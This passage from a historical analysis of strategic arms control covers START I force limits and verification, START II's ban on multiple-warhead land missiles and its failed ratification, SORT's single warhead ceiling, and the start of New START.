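| Large SLBMs | 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 360 |
| Small SLBMs | 265 | 4 | 1,060 | 795 |
| Cruise-missile bombers | 100 | 8 | 800 | Does not count |
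| **Total** | **1,379** | | **5,700** | **3,401** |

The force is within every limit. It is 221 delivery vehicles below the ceiling of 1,600 and 199 metric tons below the throw-weight limit. The heavy missiles are at their limits of 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads, and the mobile missiles carry exactly 1,100 warheads. With 2,260 warheads on submarine missiles, the missile warhead total is 1,540 + 1,100 + 2,260 = 4,900, which is also the maximum.

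The overall ceiling leaves room for 300 more warheads, but the Soviet Union could use them only for bombers, not for ballistic missiles. Another 37 cruise-missile bombers, counted at eight warheads each, would use 296, and four bombers with ordinary bombs, counted at one each, would use the rest. The Soviet Union could not add 300 bombers with ordinary bombs instead, because it would reach the limit on delivery vehicles after 221.

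The planners of this force could still rearrange it. If they retired ten heavy missiles, they could put the 100 warheads on submarines, but not on mobile ICBMs, which are already at their limit. If they retired submarine missiles, they could not add heavy or mobile ones, but they could deploy lighter MIRVed missiles in silos. No sublimit covered these, although they were as attractive a target as the heavy and mobile missiles. The Soviet Union, for example, based some SS-24s in silos, where they did not count as mobile. Replacing all 2,260 submarine warheads with 226 of these missiles, at ten warheads and 4 metric tons each, would put the full 4,900 on land and lower the total throw-weight to 3,150 metric tons. The sublimit of 3,300 that Washington had dropped would have stopped this at 660 warheads, or 66 missiles.

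### What the sublimits required of inspectors

Any limit on warheads would have required some of START I's verification. Inspectors had to check that a missile carried no more than the number of warheads attributed to it. Admiral John Howe described to Akhromeyev how this might work at sea. A Soviet inspector would choose one tube on an American submarine, and the crew would take out the missile so its warheads could be counted. The parties also exchanged full data on their forces every six months. NTI counts 335 American inspections and 243 Russian ones in the first seven years.

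The sublimits meant that each side also had to know what kind of missile it was counting. This was fairly easy for heavy ICBMs, since satellites could count the silos and every missile counted as ten warheads. Mobile missiles were much harder. Nitze said in 1988 that the features that helped them survive an attack also made them hard to verify, and that it made no sense to design inspections that left them easy to find in a war. The two sides agreed that year to keep mobile missiles in restricted areas. The missiles could disperse for exercises and occasional operations, but the other side had to be notified once dispersal began. Obukhov had also offered to open the shelter roofs about once a year for each base, and to gather rail launchers at their bases for an initial count.

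Spare missiles were the other worry. A hidden silo-based missile is of little use without a silo, but a party with spare mobile missiles and spare vehicles could secretly assemble extra launchers. Article IV therefore allowed no more than 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers. It also required factories, storage sites and repair sites for the missiles to be at least 100 kilometres from where the deployed ones operated. Because inspectors could not be sure of finding a missile after it left the factory, they counted missiles at the factory gate. American monitors did this at the Votkinsk plant in Russia, continuing work begun under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990) shows that ministers were still bargaining over factory monitoring in December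 1990, along with throw-weight, heavy missile silos and access to test data.

The test data mattered because satellite photographs cannot show a missile's throw-weight. During a flight test, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, known as telemetry. Analysts use these to estimate how much the missile can carry and how many warheads it is designed to release. The treaty counted each release manoeuvre as a warhead even if nothing came off, so that a party could not practise eight releases and declare only two warheads. Without telemetry, each side would have found it harder to check compliance with this rule, the 40-percent rule and the throw-weight ceiling. Soviet negotiators resisted handing over the data in the last months of the talks, according to the *Engineer Memoirs* interview. The parties eventually agreed to exchange all telemetry from their missile tests and not to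 encrypt it.

NTI judges that the treaty "proved to be excessively complicated, cumbersome and expensive to continue", but also says the inspections and data exchanges remained valuable to the end, long after both countries had gone below the numerical limits. The burden was unequal. Russian monitoring at an American missile plant in Utah ended after the United States stopped making the MX there in 2000, while American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until the treaty expired in December 2009.

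## START II, 1992 to 2001: the attempt to ban multiple-warhead land missiles

START I still allowed each side to keep thousands of warheads on MIRVed missiles in silos. President Bush had wanted since 1990 to eliminate these missiles in a follow-on treaty, and after the Soviet Union broke up, Russian President Boris Yeltsin was willing to do so. On 16 June 1992 the two men announced that they would eliminate all heavy ICBMs and all other MIRVed ICBMs, and cut to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads each. Both pointed out that agreement had taken only five months (*Remarks With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia Announcing Strategic Arms Reductions*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992). They signed START II in Moscow on 3 January 1993, but it never entered into force.

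Bush told reporters that each nation would determine "its own force structure within that range". This was true of the total, which a party could set as low as it liked, but START II otherwise controlled the composition of both forces more tightly than any other treaty in the series.

### The terms

Article I, in Interkomitet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set the limits in two phases.

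| Attributed warheads on | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| All deployed missiles and bombers | 4,250 | 3,500 |
| of which SLBMs | 2,160 | 1,750 |
| of which MIRVed ICBMs | 1,200 | 0 |
| of which heavy ICBMs | 650 | 0 |

The first phase was to end seven years after START I entered into force, and the second by 1 January 2003. The treaty gave some of these limits as ranges, such as 3,000 to 3,500 for the final total and 1,700 to 1,750 for SLBMs. The lower figure for the total had no legal force, according to the official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993). START I stayed in force, including its inspections and its ceiling of 1,600 delivery vehicles.

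START II let the parties remove, or "download," many more warheads from their missiles than START I had. It lifted the cap of 1,250 on the total and no longer required a party to destroy the platform that had held the warheads. But a party could still generally remove no more than four warheads from each missile. The Minuteman III could go from three warheads to one, so the United States could keep it under the ban. The United States could also keep all 18 Trident submarines, with 24 missiles each, by cutting every missile from eight warheads to four, for a total of 18 × 24 × 4 = 1,728 warheads. Removing four warheads from the Russian SS-24 or the American MX, which carried ten each, would still leave six, so the parties had to give up both missiles. The Russian SS-19 carried six warheads, but an exception let Russia remove five from each of 105 of its 170 SS-19s.

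Russia had to destroy every SS-18 because the treaty did not allow downloading of heavy missiles. To reduce the cost of the change, it could convert 90 of the silos for single-warhead missiles. It first had to pour five metres of concrete into each of these silos and fit a ring too narrow for an SS-18 to pass through.

START II also ended the discount for bombers by counting each one as the number of nuclear weapons it was equipped to carry. The hypothetical American force of 8,500 weapons, which START I would have counted as 6,000, would now have counted as 8,500. But each side could exempt up to 100 bombers by assigning them to conventional missions, provided they had never carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Either side could return these bombers to nuclear missions once, on 90 days' notice.

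### The case for the ban, and the objection in Moscow

In his letter to the Senate, Bush described MIRVed ICBMs as the most destabilising type of nuclear weapon and the American submarine force as "stabilizing". The argument came from 1970s calculations of nuclear exchanges, in which destroying a single-warhead silo takes more warheads than the silo holds, making it a less tempting target than a MIRVed ICBM. START I had reduced the number of MIRVed ICBMs, and START II would have eliminated them on both sides. It would also have ended the option, allowed under START I, of moving submarine warheads into silos.

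Washington also made a concession. Nitze had refused a separate limit on SLBM warheads in 1987, but START II limited them to about half of the 3,456 that 18 submarines could carry with eight warheads on each missile.

Yeltsin said in June 1992 that Russia was abandoning the "ominous parity" that had left half its people below the poverty line. If Russia did not need to match the United States, it would lose little from the ban, because it could scrap its MIRVed missiles and stop at whatever total it could afford. Many members of the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, disagreed. The army was in decay, and they saw nuclear parity with the United States as almost the only remaining sign that Russia was a great power.

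The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) sets out the objections raised in the Duma. The treaty banned the multiple-warhead land missiles at the core of the Russian force, while most American warheads were on submarines, where MIRVs remained legal. A report for the Communist deputies complained that the treaty virtually preserved the existing structure of American forces. This was a fair description of the missiles and submarines, but not of the warheads on them.

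Downloading added to the grievance because Russia would have to destroy missiles where the United States could just remove warheads. Two Russian critics calculated that the Americans could keep about 2,000 of these warheads in storage, ready to put back. American plans from 1994 support this estimate. The United States intended to deploy 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each and 336 Tridents with five each. Restoring two warheads to each Minuteman and three to each Trident would have added 1,000 + 1,008 = 2,008 warheads.

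### What it would have cost Russia to keep up

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* gives illustrative forces for each side under START II.

| | US delivery vehicles | US warheads | Russian delivery vehicles | Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 500 | 500 | 805 | 805 |
| SLBMs | 336 | 1,680 | 228 | 1,512 |
| Bombers | 97 | 1,276 | 78 | 936 |
| **Total** | **933** | **3,456** | **1,111** | **3,253** |

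The United States could have reached its START II force levels with weapons it already had. Russia would have needed 805 ICBMs, 13 missile submarines and 78 bombers, and most analysts doubted it could pay for them.

The ICBMs were the main difficulty. In July 2009, a year and a half after the two governments' last deadline for START II, Russia had 241 single-warhead ICBMs. With 105 downloaded SS-19s it would have had 346, which was 459 fewer than it needed. Russia had planned to build up to 30 new SS-27 (Topol-M) missiles a year, which would have closed the gap in about 15 years, but it added fewer than ten a year. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russia's new arms development* (2009) puts the average at about six, and at that rate building 459 missiles would take more than 75 years. If Russia had put three warheads on each new missile, which the treaty forbade, it would have needed only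 153.

The Duma had heard similar figures in 1996, when Lev Rokhlin, who chaired its defence committee, estimated that Russia would have to build 500 to 700 extra single-warhead missiles to reach the permitted level. He put the cost at $40 billion to $50 billion, including silos and other infrastructure.

A treaty that lowers the ceiling on warheads can leave a country with more missiles to build. Suppose a country has 200 missiles with ten warheads each, and a treaty halves its limit from 2,000 warheads to 1,000. If the country can choose its own mix, it scraps 100 missiles and builds nothing. If the treaty also bans multiple-warhead missiles, the country must scrap all 200 and can reach the new ceiling only by building 1,000 single-warhead missiles. In general, if *C* is the ceiling, *E* the number of warheads on weapons the country already has and may keep, and *m* the number allowed on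 each new missile, the country must build (*C* − *E*)/*m* missiles to reach the ceiling. Banning multiple-warhead missiles lowers both *E* and *m*, which increases the number it must build.

Countries build up to a treaty's ceiling to match a rival that can reach it cheaply, not because the treaty requires it. START II's defenders in Moscow therefore thought Rokhlin had made the wrong comparison. Russia could not afford START I levels either, because its old missiles were wearing out and the factory that had made the SS-18 was now in Ukraine. If Russian forces were going to shrink to about 1,500 warheads anyway, only a treaty could make the United States reduce its forces too. Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin, made this argument to the Duma. According to an account published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he said that in ten years the American ability to retaliate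 after a first strike would be 15 times Russia's if the United States stayed at START I levels, and three times Russia's under START II.

The defenders also said that Russia would lose only missiles it was about to retire, but they underestimated how long the old missiles could last. In July 2009 Russia still had 104 SS-18s and 120 SS-19s, which counted as 1,760 warheads under START I. Those totals could include launchers that were no longer in use, but the opponents who had wanted to extend the missiles' service lives had a workable alternative.

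### The Helsinki remedy

President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin tried to meet these objections at Helsinki in March 1997. Their terms are in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997). A third treaty, START III, would limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads by the end of 2007 and include measures to destroy warheads, to address the worry that the United States would put its stored warheads back. The MIRV ban would stay, but Russia would have until the end of 2007, five years longer than before, to eliminate the launchers that START II banned, though it would have to deactivate them by the end of 2003.

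The lower ceiling would have helped Russia, but how much depended on how many submarines it kept. The Congressional Research Service considered a fleet of 13 submarines with 1,512 warheads, but also thought Russia might be left with as few as six, carrying 384. The table below adds each fleet to the same 346 ICBMs and 78 bombers with 936 weapons, and shows how many more single-warhead ICBMs Russia would have needed to reach each ceiling.

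| Warhead ceiling | Extra ICBMs with 13 submarines | Extra ICBMs with six submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 (START II) | 706 | 1,834 |
| 3,000 | 206 | 1,334 |
| 2,500 (START III, upper figure) | 0 | 834 |
| 2,000 (START III, lower figure) | 0 | 334 |
| 1,500 (Russian preference) | 0 | 0 |

With six submarines, Russia could not legally have reached even 3,000 warheads, because it would have needed 1,854 delivery vehicles and START I allowed 1,600. New submarines would have reduced the shortfall, but they cost money too. This is why Russian officials kept asking for a limit of 1,500 warheads or fewer, which would have let Russia accept the ban and still match the United States with weapons it expected to have. The Clinton administration refused to go that low, saying that this and other parts of the Russian proposal would weaken the American deterrent.

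The order of events was another weakness, because formal talks on START III would begin only after START II entered into force. *Arms Control after START II* (Woolf and Goldman, 2001) explains that Washington insisted on this partly to stop the new negotiations from undoing what it had won in START II. The Duma therefore had to accept the ban first and trust that the lower ceiling would follow. Critics replied that the United States would have little reason to negotiate another treaty once it had START II.

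### Missile defence, NATO and the vote

The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. By the time the Duma voted in April 2000, the treaty had become tied to several other disputes.

One dispute was over NATO's plan to admit countries in Central and Eastern Europe. The Helsinki summit ended without agreement on it, RFE/RL (1997) reported. Some deputies argued that NATO could now move tactical nuclear weapons close enough to hit strategic targets in Russia. In 1998 the Duma was fighting Yeltsin over his choice of prime minister, and fewer than 50 deputies came to a meeting on START II, though the organisers had expected more than 150. The Duma's leaders planned a debate for that December but postponed it, first because they had no law to finance the nuclear forces and then because of American and British air strikes on Iraq. They rescheduled it for 2 April 1999, then cancelled it when NATO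 began bombing Yugoslavia.

Missile defence was harder to put aside. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country a single defensive site with no more than 100 interceptors. In January 1999 the Clinton administration said it would seek changes to the treaty so that it could build a site in Alaska to protect the whole country. A hundred interceptors could stop only a small share of 3,000 warheads, but the Communist deputy Yuri Maslyukov had predicted that Russia might have as few as 300 by 2010. MIRVed missiles were also the cheapest way to overwhelm a defence, so deputies who feared the American system had one more reason to keep them.

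Parties allied with Putin won control of the Duma in December 1999, and Yeltsin resigned on the last day of the year. The Duma approved the treaty on 14 April 2000, three weeks after Putin's election as president. Its ratification law, however, prevented START II from entering into force until the United States approved the extended deadline and the 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty. The law also gave Russia grounds to withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty or if nuclear weapons appeared on the territory of new NATO members. Two days before the vote, Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000), in *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk*, had doubted that the Duma's approval would be enough to get the treaty implemented.

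Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, where opponents of the ABM Treaty probably had the votes to defeat them. His successor, George W. Bush, withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, effective 13 June 2002. The next day the Russian Foreign Ministry declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound by START II. In its statement, included in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), the ministry accused the United States of refusing to ratify the treaty. In fact the Senate had approved the original text but never received the agreement extending its deadline, so the US and Russian legislatures had approved different versions.

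### How much the ban was to blame

START II was already stalled when Russia abandoned it in 2002. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II* (2022) gives the usual explanation, missile defence, and attributes the treaty's end to Russia's response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls the Russian announcement "more symbolic than substantive", because the conditions Russia set when it ratified the treaty in 2000 had already made entry into force unlikely. The two presidents had also signed SORT, which dropped the MIRV ban, three weeks before the announcement.

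The Duma eventually approved START II, which is the strongest evidence against blaming the composition rules. The ban was the same in 2000 as in 1993, but the president, the parliament and the deadline had changed. NATO enlargement doesn't explain the outcome either, because the Duma approved the treaty a year after the alliance admitted its first new members since the Cold War, in March 1999.

But the ban helps explain why approval took so long. Rokhlin and the Communists were attacking the treaty over force structure and cost in 1996, more than two years before Clinton proposed changing the ABM Treaty, and the Helsinki terms were largely an attempt to answer their objections. The ban also made START II more valuable to Washington than to Moscow, as Woolf and Goldman point out, and deputies concluded that they could withhold approval to gain leverage on NATO, Iraq and Yugoslavia. Even after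 the vote, many Russians wanted to reverse the ban, because a few new missiles with several warheads each would cost less than many single-warhead missiles.

The delay mattered because the Senate's views were changing too. Woolf and Goldman think the Senate might have approved Clinton's planned package of the extended deadline and the ABM agreements in 1997 or 1998, when support for START II was strong. By 2000 more senators wanted a national missile defence, and opposition to the ABM Treaty may have outweighed support for START II.

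## SORT, 2001 to 2009: one ceiling and no rules on composition

By 2001 START II was stalled, and both presidents wanted far fewer warheads than the 6,000 START I allowed. George W. Bush had promised to cut American weapons to the lowest number consistent with national security. Vladimir Putin had proposed a limit of 1,500 warheads each, which suited a Russian force that was shrinking for lack of money. Their agreement, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT, also known as the Moscow Treaty), took about five months to negotiate and runs to fewer than 500 words. It set one ceiling on warheads and let each country decide the makeup of its own force.

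### From an announcement to a treaty

On 13 November 2001, during a summit with Putin in Washington, Bush announced that the United States would reduce its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. The range came from the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, a study of what American forces needed to do, and Bush had not asked Russia to agree to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said the two countries did not need "endless hours of arms control discussions" and thought a handshake would be enough. In hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell later summed up the message to Putin: "You can MIRV your missiles, you can keep more, you can go lower."

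Putin welcomed the cut but wanted a treaty. When talks began in January 2002, Russia asked for a treaty like START I but with a lower limit, including fixed counting rules, inspections and the destruction of launchers. It also wanted a statement that American missile defences would not threaten its forces. By some reports, Russia proposed counting every missile and bomber at the most warheads it could carry, with no allowance for downloading. Under that rule, a party could have lowered its total only by destroying delivery vehicles, and stored warheads would have mattered little because there would have been nothing to put them on.

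Pentagon officials opposed any binding limit on offensive weapons. Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators he saw "no reason to try to dictate the size and composition" of Russia's forces by legal means (*US Congressional Testimony, February 2002*). He argued that in a formal negotiation both sides would keep weapons they no longer needed as bargaining chips. He added that the United States did not negotiate with Britain or France about their nuclear forces, and that Russia was no longer an enemy. He also thought a government that felt threatened would rearm regardless of what it had signed, and cited Russia's refusal in 1995 to meet its obligations under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

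This reversed American policy. Since the 1970s American negotiators had tried to use treaties to move Soviet warheads out of large missiles in silos, and in START II they had persuaded Russia to give up all its MIRVed ICBMs. Now the Pentagon wanted to structure American forces as it chose and was ready to let Russia do the same.

Powell favoured a binding agreement, partly because it would help Putin against critics at home. In March Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, insisted that the White House submit any agreement to the Senate as a treaty. Bush accepted that "there needs to be a document that outlives both of us". Russia made concessions on the terms. Its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had already said that warheads taken off missiles could stay in storage for a time, and in early May Russia apparently dropped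 its demand for START I's counting rules.

American negotiators reportedly also asked for the right to withdraw on 45 days' notice, and to exceed the limit briefly without withdrawing. The final text allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason, whereas START I required six months' notice and a threat to the country's supreme interests. The two governments could not agree on a title. The United States reportedly objected to the word "arms" because it might have implied that the parties had to destroy weapons, so the Russian version refers to reductions in "potentials". Bush and Putin signed both versions in Moscow on 24 May 2002.

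### Article I

Article I of SORT sets the whole limit in two sentences. The first obliges each party to reduce its "strategic nuclear warheads" so that by 31 December 2012 the total "does not exceed 1700-2200". A range cannot work as a ceiling, so only the upper figure was binding. The second sentence lets each party "determine for itself the composition and structure of its strategic offensive arms". SALT II had given the parties a similar right, but within four nested ceilings, whereas SORT limited only the total.

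The treaty does not define a strategic nuclear warhead. It requires each party to make its reductions "as stated by" its president in late 2001. Bush had spoken of operationally deployed warheads, while Putin had first proposed a cut by at least a factor of three, and then a level of 1,500 to 2,200, without saying which warheads he meant. Powell told the Senate that the United States had proposed a detailed definition, "but we did not achieve it". Each government could therefore use its own definition. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*, Moscow never publicly said which warheads it thought the treaty limited.

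SORT also set no interim levels. According to the administration's official commentary, in the Arms Control Association's *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002), each party could keep as many warheads as it liked until the last day of 2012, provided it stayed within START I. But START I was due to end in December 2009, and SORT was due to expire on 31 December 2012. The two countries would therefore have had no limit on deployed warheads for three years, then a limit for one day. New START replaced SORT in February 2011, before that limit took effect.

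SORT also put no limit on delivery vehicles, heavy missiles, mobile missiles or throw-weight. START I still limited all of these, but both forces had shrunk so far that its limits hardly mattered. The U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) gives the official figures for 1 January 2009.

| START I limit | Ceiling | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
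| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 814 | 1,198 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 154 | 104 | 0 |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | 195 | 0 |
| Throw-weight (metric tons) | 3,600 | 2,302 | 1,717 |

Russia could have doubled its road-mobile force or built dozens of new MIRVed missiles without reaching any of these ceilings. In practice, both countries had almost complete freedom to mix while START I was still in force.

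### What counted as a warhead

Powell set out the American definition in his letter to Bush, printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002). "Operationally deployed" warheads were those on ICBMs in their launchers, those on SLBMs in their launch tubes aboard submarines, and bombs and cruise missiles loaded on heavy bombers or stored at bomber bases. Warheads stored elsewhere did not count, nor did a small number of spares at the bomber bases. A submarine in overhaul counted as zero because it had no missiles aboard.

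Feith called this "truth in advertising" because it left out the "phantom warheads" that a country could deploy but did not. Four Trident submarines illustrate his point. The Navy was converting them to conventional missions but kept their launch tubes, so START I went on counting nuclear missiles that were no longer there. But START I also undercounted the weapons on many bombers, listing them at well below their capacity. The Congressional Research Service puts the American warhead total for July 2009 at 5,916 under START I's rules, and at more than 7,000 if every B-52 and B-2 had carried a full load.

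Under START I's counting rules, the United States could not have met the new ceiling and kept the force it was planning. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the planned force of 2,200 warheads would have counted as nearly 4,000 if the total had included all the warheads that the converted submarines, the submarines in overhaul and the bombers on conventional duty could carry. START I's count was higher still, because it also included most of the warheads the United States had removed from its missiles.

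The table below compares the two methods. The START I column uses the official figures for January 2009. The other column shows one possible force of 2,200 warheads, chosen from the ranges the Congressional Research Service gives for American plans.

| Part of the American force | START I count | Operationally deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III silos | 1,250 | 500 |
| 12 Trident submarines in service | 2,304 | 1,152 |
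| 2 Trident submarines in overhaul | 384 | 0 |
| 4 converted submarines | 576 | 0 |
| Bombers | 1,062 | 548 |
| **Total** | **5,576** | **2,200** |

Submarines that carried no nuclear missiles account for 960 of the 3,376-warhead difference. Another 1,152 come from loading each Trident missile with four warheads instead of eight. Silos account for 750, partly because the United States had removed 100 ICBMs without destroying their silos. The rest are bomber weapons.

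The Federation of American Scientists reported on 9 February 2009 that the United States had reached 2,200 deployed warheads, according to NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*. The official START I count, then less than six weeks old, was 5,576.

Russia's total is harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service gives two START I counts for July 2009, 3,897 in its text and 4,864 in a table. The lower count is right. It is close to the State Department's January 2009 figure of 3,909, and the table's rows add up to only 4,138. The ICBMs listed in the text count as 2,001 warheads and the 76 bombers as 608. Adding the 1,288 submarine warheads that Russia reported in January gives 3,897.

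Russia never declared how many strategic warheads it had deployed. NTI cites an outside estimate of close to 2,600 for January 2010. If that is roughly correct, which country had more warheads depended on the counting rule. Under START I's rules, the United States had about 1,700 more than Russia at the start of 2009. Counting only deployed warheads, it had about 400 fewer. To get down to 2,200 under START I's rules, the United States would have had to remove another 3,376 warheads from the count and Russia about 1,700, so the American definition spared the United States about twice as many reductions as it could have spared Russia.

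### Two possible Russian forces

Being allowed to keep MIRVs mattered more to Russia than the definition did. Under START II, Russia would have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles to keep up with the United States. SORT let it put three or four warheads on each new missile instead.

The Congressional Research Service describes two forces Russia might have had after about ten years. Both include six submarines with 384 warheads and, apparently, 65 bombers with 780.

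| | Higher force | Lower force |
|---|---|---|
| New ICBMs built each year | 30 | 10 |
| Warheads on each new ICBM | 3 | 1 |
| ICBM warheads | 900 | 460 |
| Submarine and bomber warheads | 1,164 | 1,164 |
| **Total** | **2,064** | **1,624** |

The two forces differ in both production rate and warheads per missile, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of MIRVs. Ten missiles a year for ten years would also provide only 100 warheads, so the lower total implicitly assumes another 360 on older missiles that Russia kept in service. The higher force includes no older ICBMs.

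From new missiles alone, Russia would have 300 ICBM warheads after ten years if it added 30 missiles a year with one warhead each, or 900 with three each. At ten missiles a year, it would have 100 or 300. Ten missiles a year with three warheads each therefore provide as many warheads as 30 a year with one. Russia had been adding fewer than ten new ICBMs a year, so a much larger building programme was unlikely, and putting more warheads on each missile was a cheap substitute.

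Both projected forces are below 2,200, so on these assumptions SORT's ceiling would not have restricted Russia. The treaty gave Russia an American commitment to come down to a level Russia could match. Some Russian commentators praised SORT because it let Russia keep its old SS-18s and SS-19s or put several warheads on its new missiles. Officials in Moscow also valued having a formal treaty at all, as a sign that the United States still treated Russia as an equal in arms control.

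### Objections and replies

The Senate approved the treaty by 95 votes to 0 on 6 March 2003. Republicans liked the flexibility, and many Democrats hoped deeper cuts would follow. But the 2002 hearings contain a detailed argument about what the treaty left out.

Biden, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was concerned that the cuts were reversible. Powell pointed out that no earlier treaty had required the parties to destroy warheads. Biden replied that earlier treaties had required them to destroy launchers, which left no missile to put the removed warheads back on. Under SORT, the missile could stay in its silo while the warhead was stored and later put back on it. START I would have done little to prevent this reloading, since it already counted most of the missiles as fully loaded.

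The planned American force gave Biden grounds for concern. Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the administration planned to keep nearly the same force structure the Pentagon had recommended in 1994, with "exactly the same" bombers and submarines (Arms Control Association, 2002). The 1994 plan was for about 3,500 warheads. Most of the further cut to 2,200 would come from taking warheads off missiles and not counting some vehicles. The 1994 plan had put five warheads on each Trident missile, so leaving out two submarines in overhaul, with 24 missiles each, lowered the total by 240 warheads without changing the fleet.

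In reply, Powell said that the United States would retire its 50 Peacekeeper ICBMs (the MX, with ten warheads each) and take four submarines out of nuclear service. These steps would remove about 1,100 warheads and be very hard to reverse. He put the total of deployed and reserve warheads at around 4,600, so a deployed force of 2,200 would leave about 2,400 in reserve. Feith had said that returning reserve warheads to missiles and bombers would take weeks to years. The administration wanted this reserve in case relations with other countries worsened or one type of warhead developed a fault, since the United States could not manufacture new warheads at the time. Senators also asked why downloaded missiles should not have new platforms with fewer places for warheads, much as START I had sometimes required. Powell answered in writing that new platforms would cost too much and reduce flexibility.

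Accounts differ on how hard Russia pressed on stored warheads. The Congressional Research Service, relying largely on press reports, writes that Russia at first insisted on eliminating them. Powell told the Senate that Russian negotiators proposed eliminating launchers but never proposed a way to dismantle warheads. Both accounts may be true, since Russian officials made demands in public as well as in the negotiations. After the signing, General Yuri Baluyevsky of the Russian General Staff said that the treaty's joint commission could still settle the question of storage. The United States did not agree, and the commission never discussed the issue.

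The return of MIRVed ICBMs revived the problem of crisis stability. Biden argued that Russia would keep these missiles on high alert for fear of losing them. If the higher Russian force were all in silos, an attacker firing two warheads at each silo would need 600 warheads to threaten all 900 ICBM warheads, compared with 1,800 if each missile carried only one.

Powell did not dispute the arithmetic, but he said that sublimits and bans had belonged to "now outdated concepts of strategic stability", which two hostile countries had needed to reduce the incentive to start a nuclear war. "Now we have nothing to go to war about," he told the committee. He added that Russia would probably retire most of its SS-18s and SS-19s by 2012 because of their age. In 2009 Russia still had 224 of these missiles.

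Senator John Kerry thought this reply was inconsistent with the rest of the American position. If Russia was now a partner, he could not see which other country would require 1,700 warheads. If the warheads were a hedge against renewed Russian hostility, he thought the United States should want inspections and the destruction of weapons for the same reason. Powell answered that Russia still had thousands of warheads, that other countries had or wanted nuclear weapons, and that nobody could predict the next ten years. This explained the hedge, but Powell also conceded Kerry's premise that good relations might not last. Sublimits on MIRVed missiles are meant for a crisis, so friendly relations do not show that they are unnecessary.

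Powell told the Senate that the treaty was "not constructed to be verifiable" under the standard in American law and did not need to be. The United States had chosen its level regardless of what Russia did, so Russian cheating would not change the number it needed. An amendment that would have required annual intelligence reports on how well the United States could monitor Russia's compliance failed 45 to 50.

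### Inspections borrowed from START I

SORT could be shorter than 500 words partly because it relied on START I, which ran to hundreds of pages and was still operating. In Article II the parties agreed that START I remained in force, and in a separate declaration they said that its provisions would provide the foundation for confidence in further reductions. START I's data exchanges, notifications, inspections and missile test data continued to show each government how many delivery vehicles the other had and where they were.

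The arrangement had two weaknesses. First, START I inspections did not verify the number that SORT limited. Inspectors could confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than START I attributed to it, but the treaty did not require the owner to show that it carried fewer. During inspections of Trident missiles, for example, the US Navy hid the warheads' design under a cover with eight spaces. Inspectors could see that there were no more than eight warheads, but not whether every space held one, so they could not confirm the load of four on which the American total of 2,200 depended. Press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service said that American intelligence agencies thought Russia could deploy a few hundred warheads above the limit without detection.

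Better methods were available. Early in the talks, American officials suggested more detailed exchanges of information and additional kinds of inspection. The parties could have declared the number of warheads on each type of missile and let inspectors check it, or let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. But Russia wanted a formal system with specified inspections, while the United States preferred looser cooperation, and they postponed the matter until after the signing. A working group on transparency met only four times, the last in January 2005. The treaty's joint commission first met in April 2004, and the United States was already worried that year about how Russia would count its reductions, a question that an agreed definition would have settled.

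The second weakness was that START I would expire on 5 December 2009, three years before SORT's deadline. Senator Richard Lugar raised this gap at the first hearing, and Powell replied that the two governments had seven years to deal with it. He added that they could not extend START I in a bilateral treaty, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were also parties.

The two sides began to discuss the problem in 2006. Russia wanted a new treaty with the definitions and detailed rules that SORT lacked, but the Bush administration was at first willing only to extend some of START I's monitoring informally. In 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2009), the administration agreed to negotiate a treaty with monitoring provisions, but on the less formal model of SORT. By December 2008 the two sides had accepted that they would have to leave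 the work to Barack Obama's administration, which would have less than a year before the inspections ended.

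## New START, 2009 to 2018: three ceilings and a count of actual warheads

In April 2009 Presidents Barack Obama of the United States and Dmitry Medvedev of Russia told their negotiators to write a new treaty with lower limits than SORT's. By July they had agreed that the limits would fall between 1,500 and 1,675 for warheads and between 500 and 1,100 for delivery vehicles. The talks ran past START I's expiry on 5 December, and the two presidents signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It replaced SORT when it entered into force on 5 February 2011.

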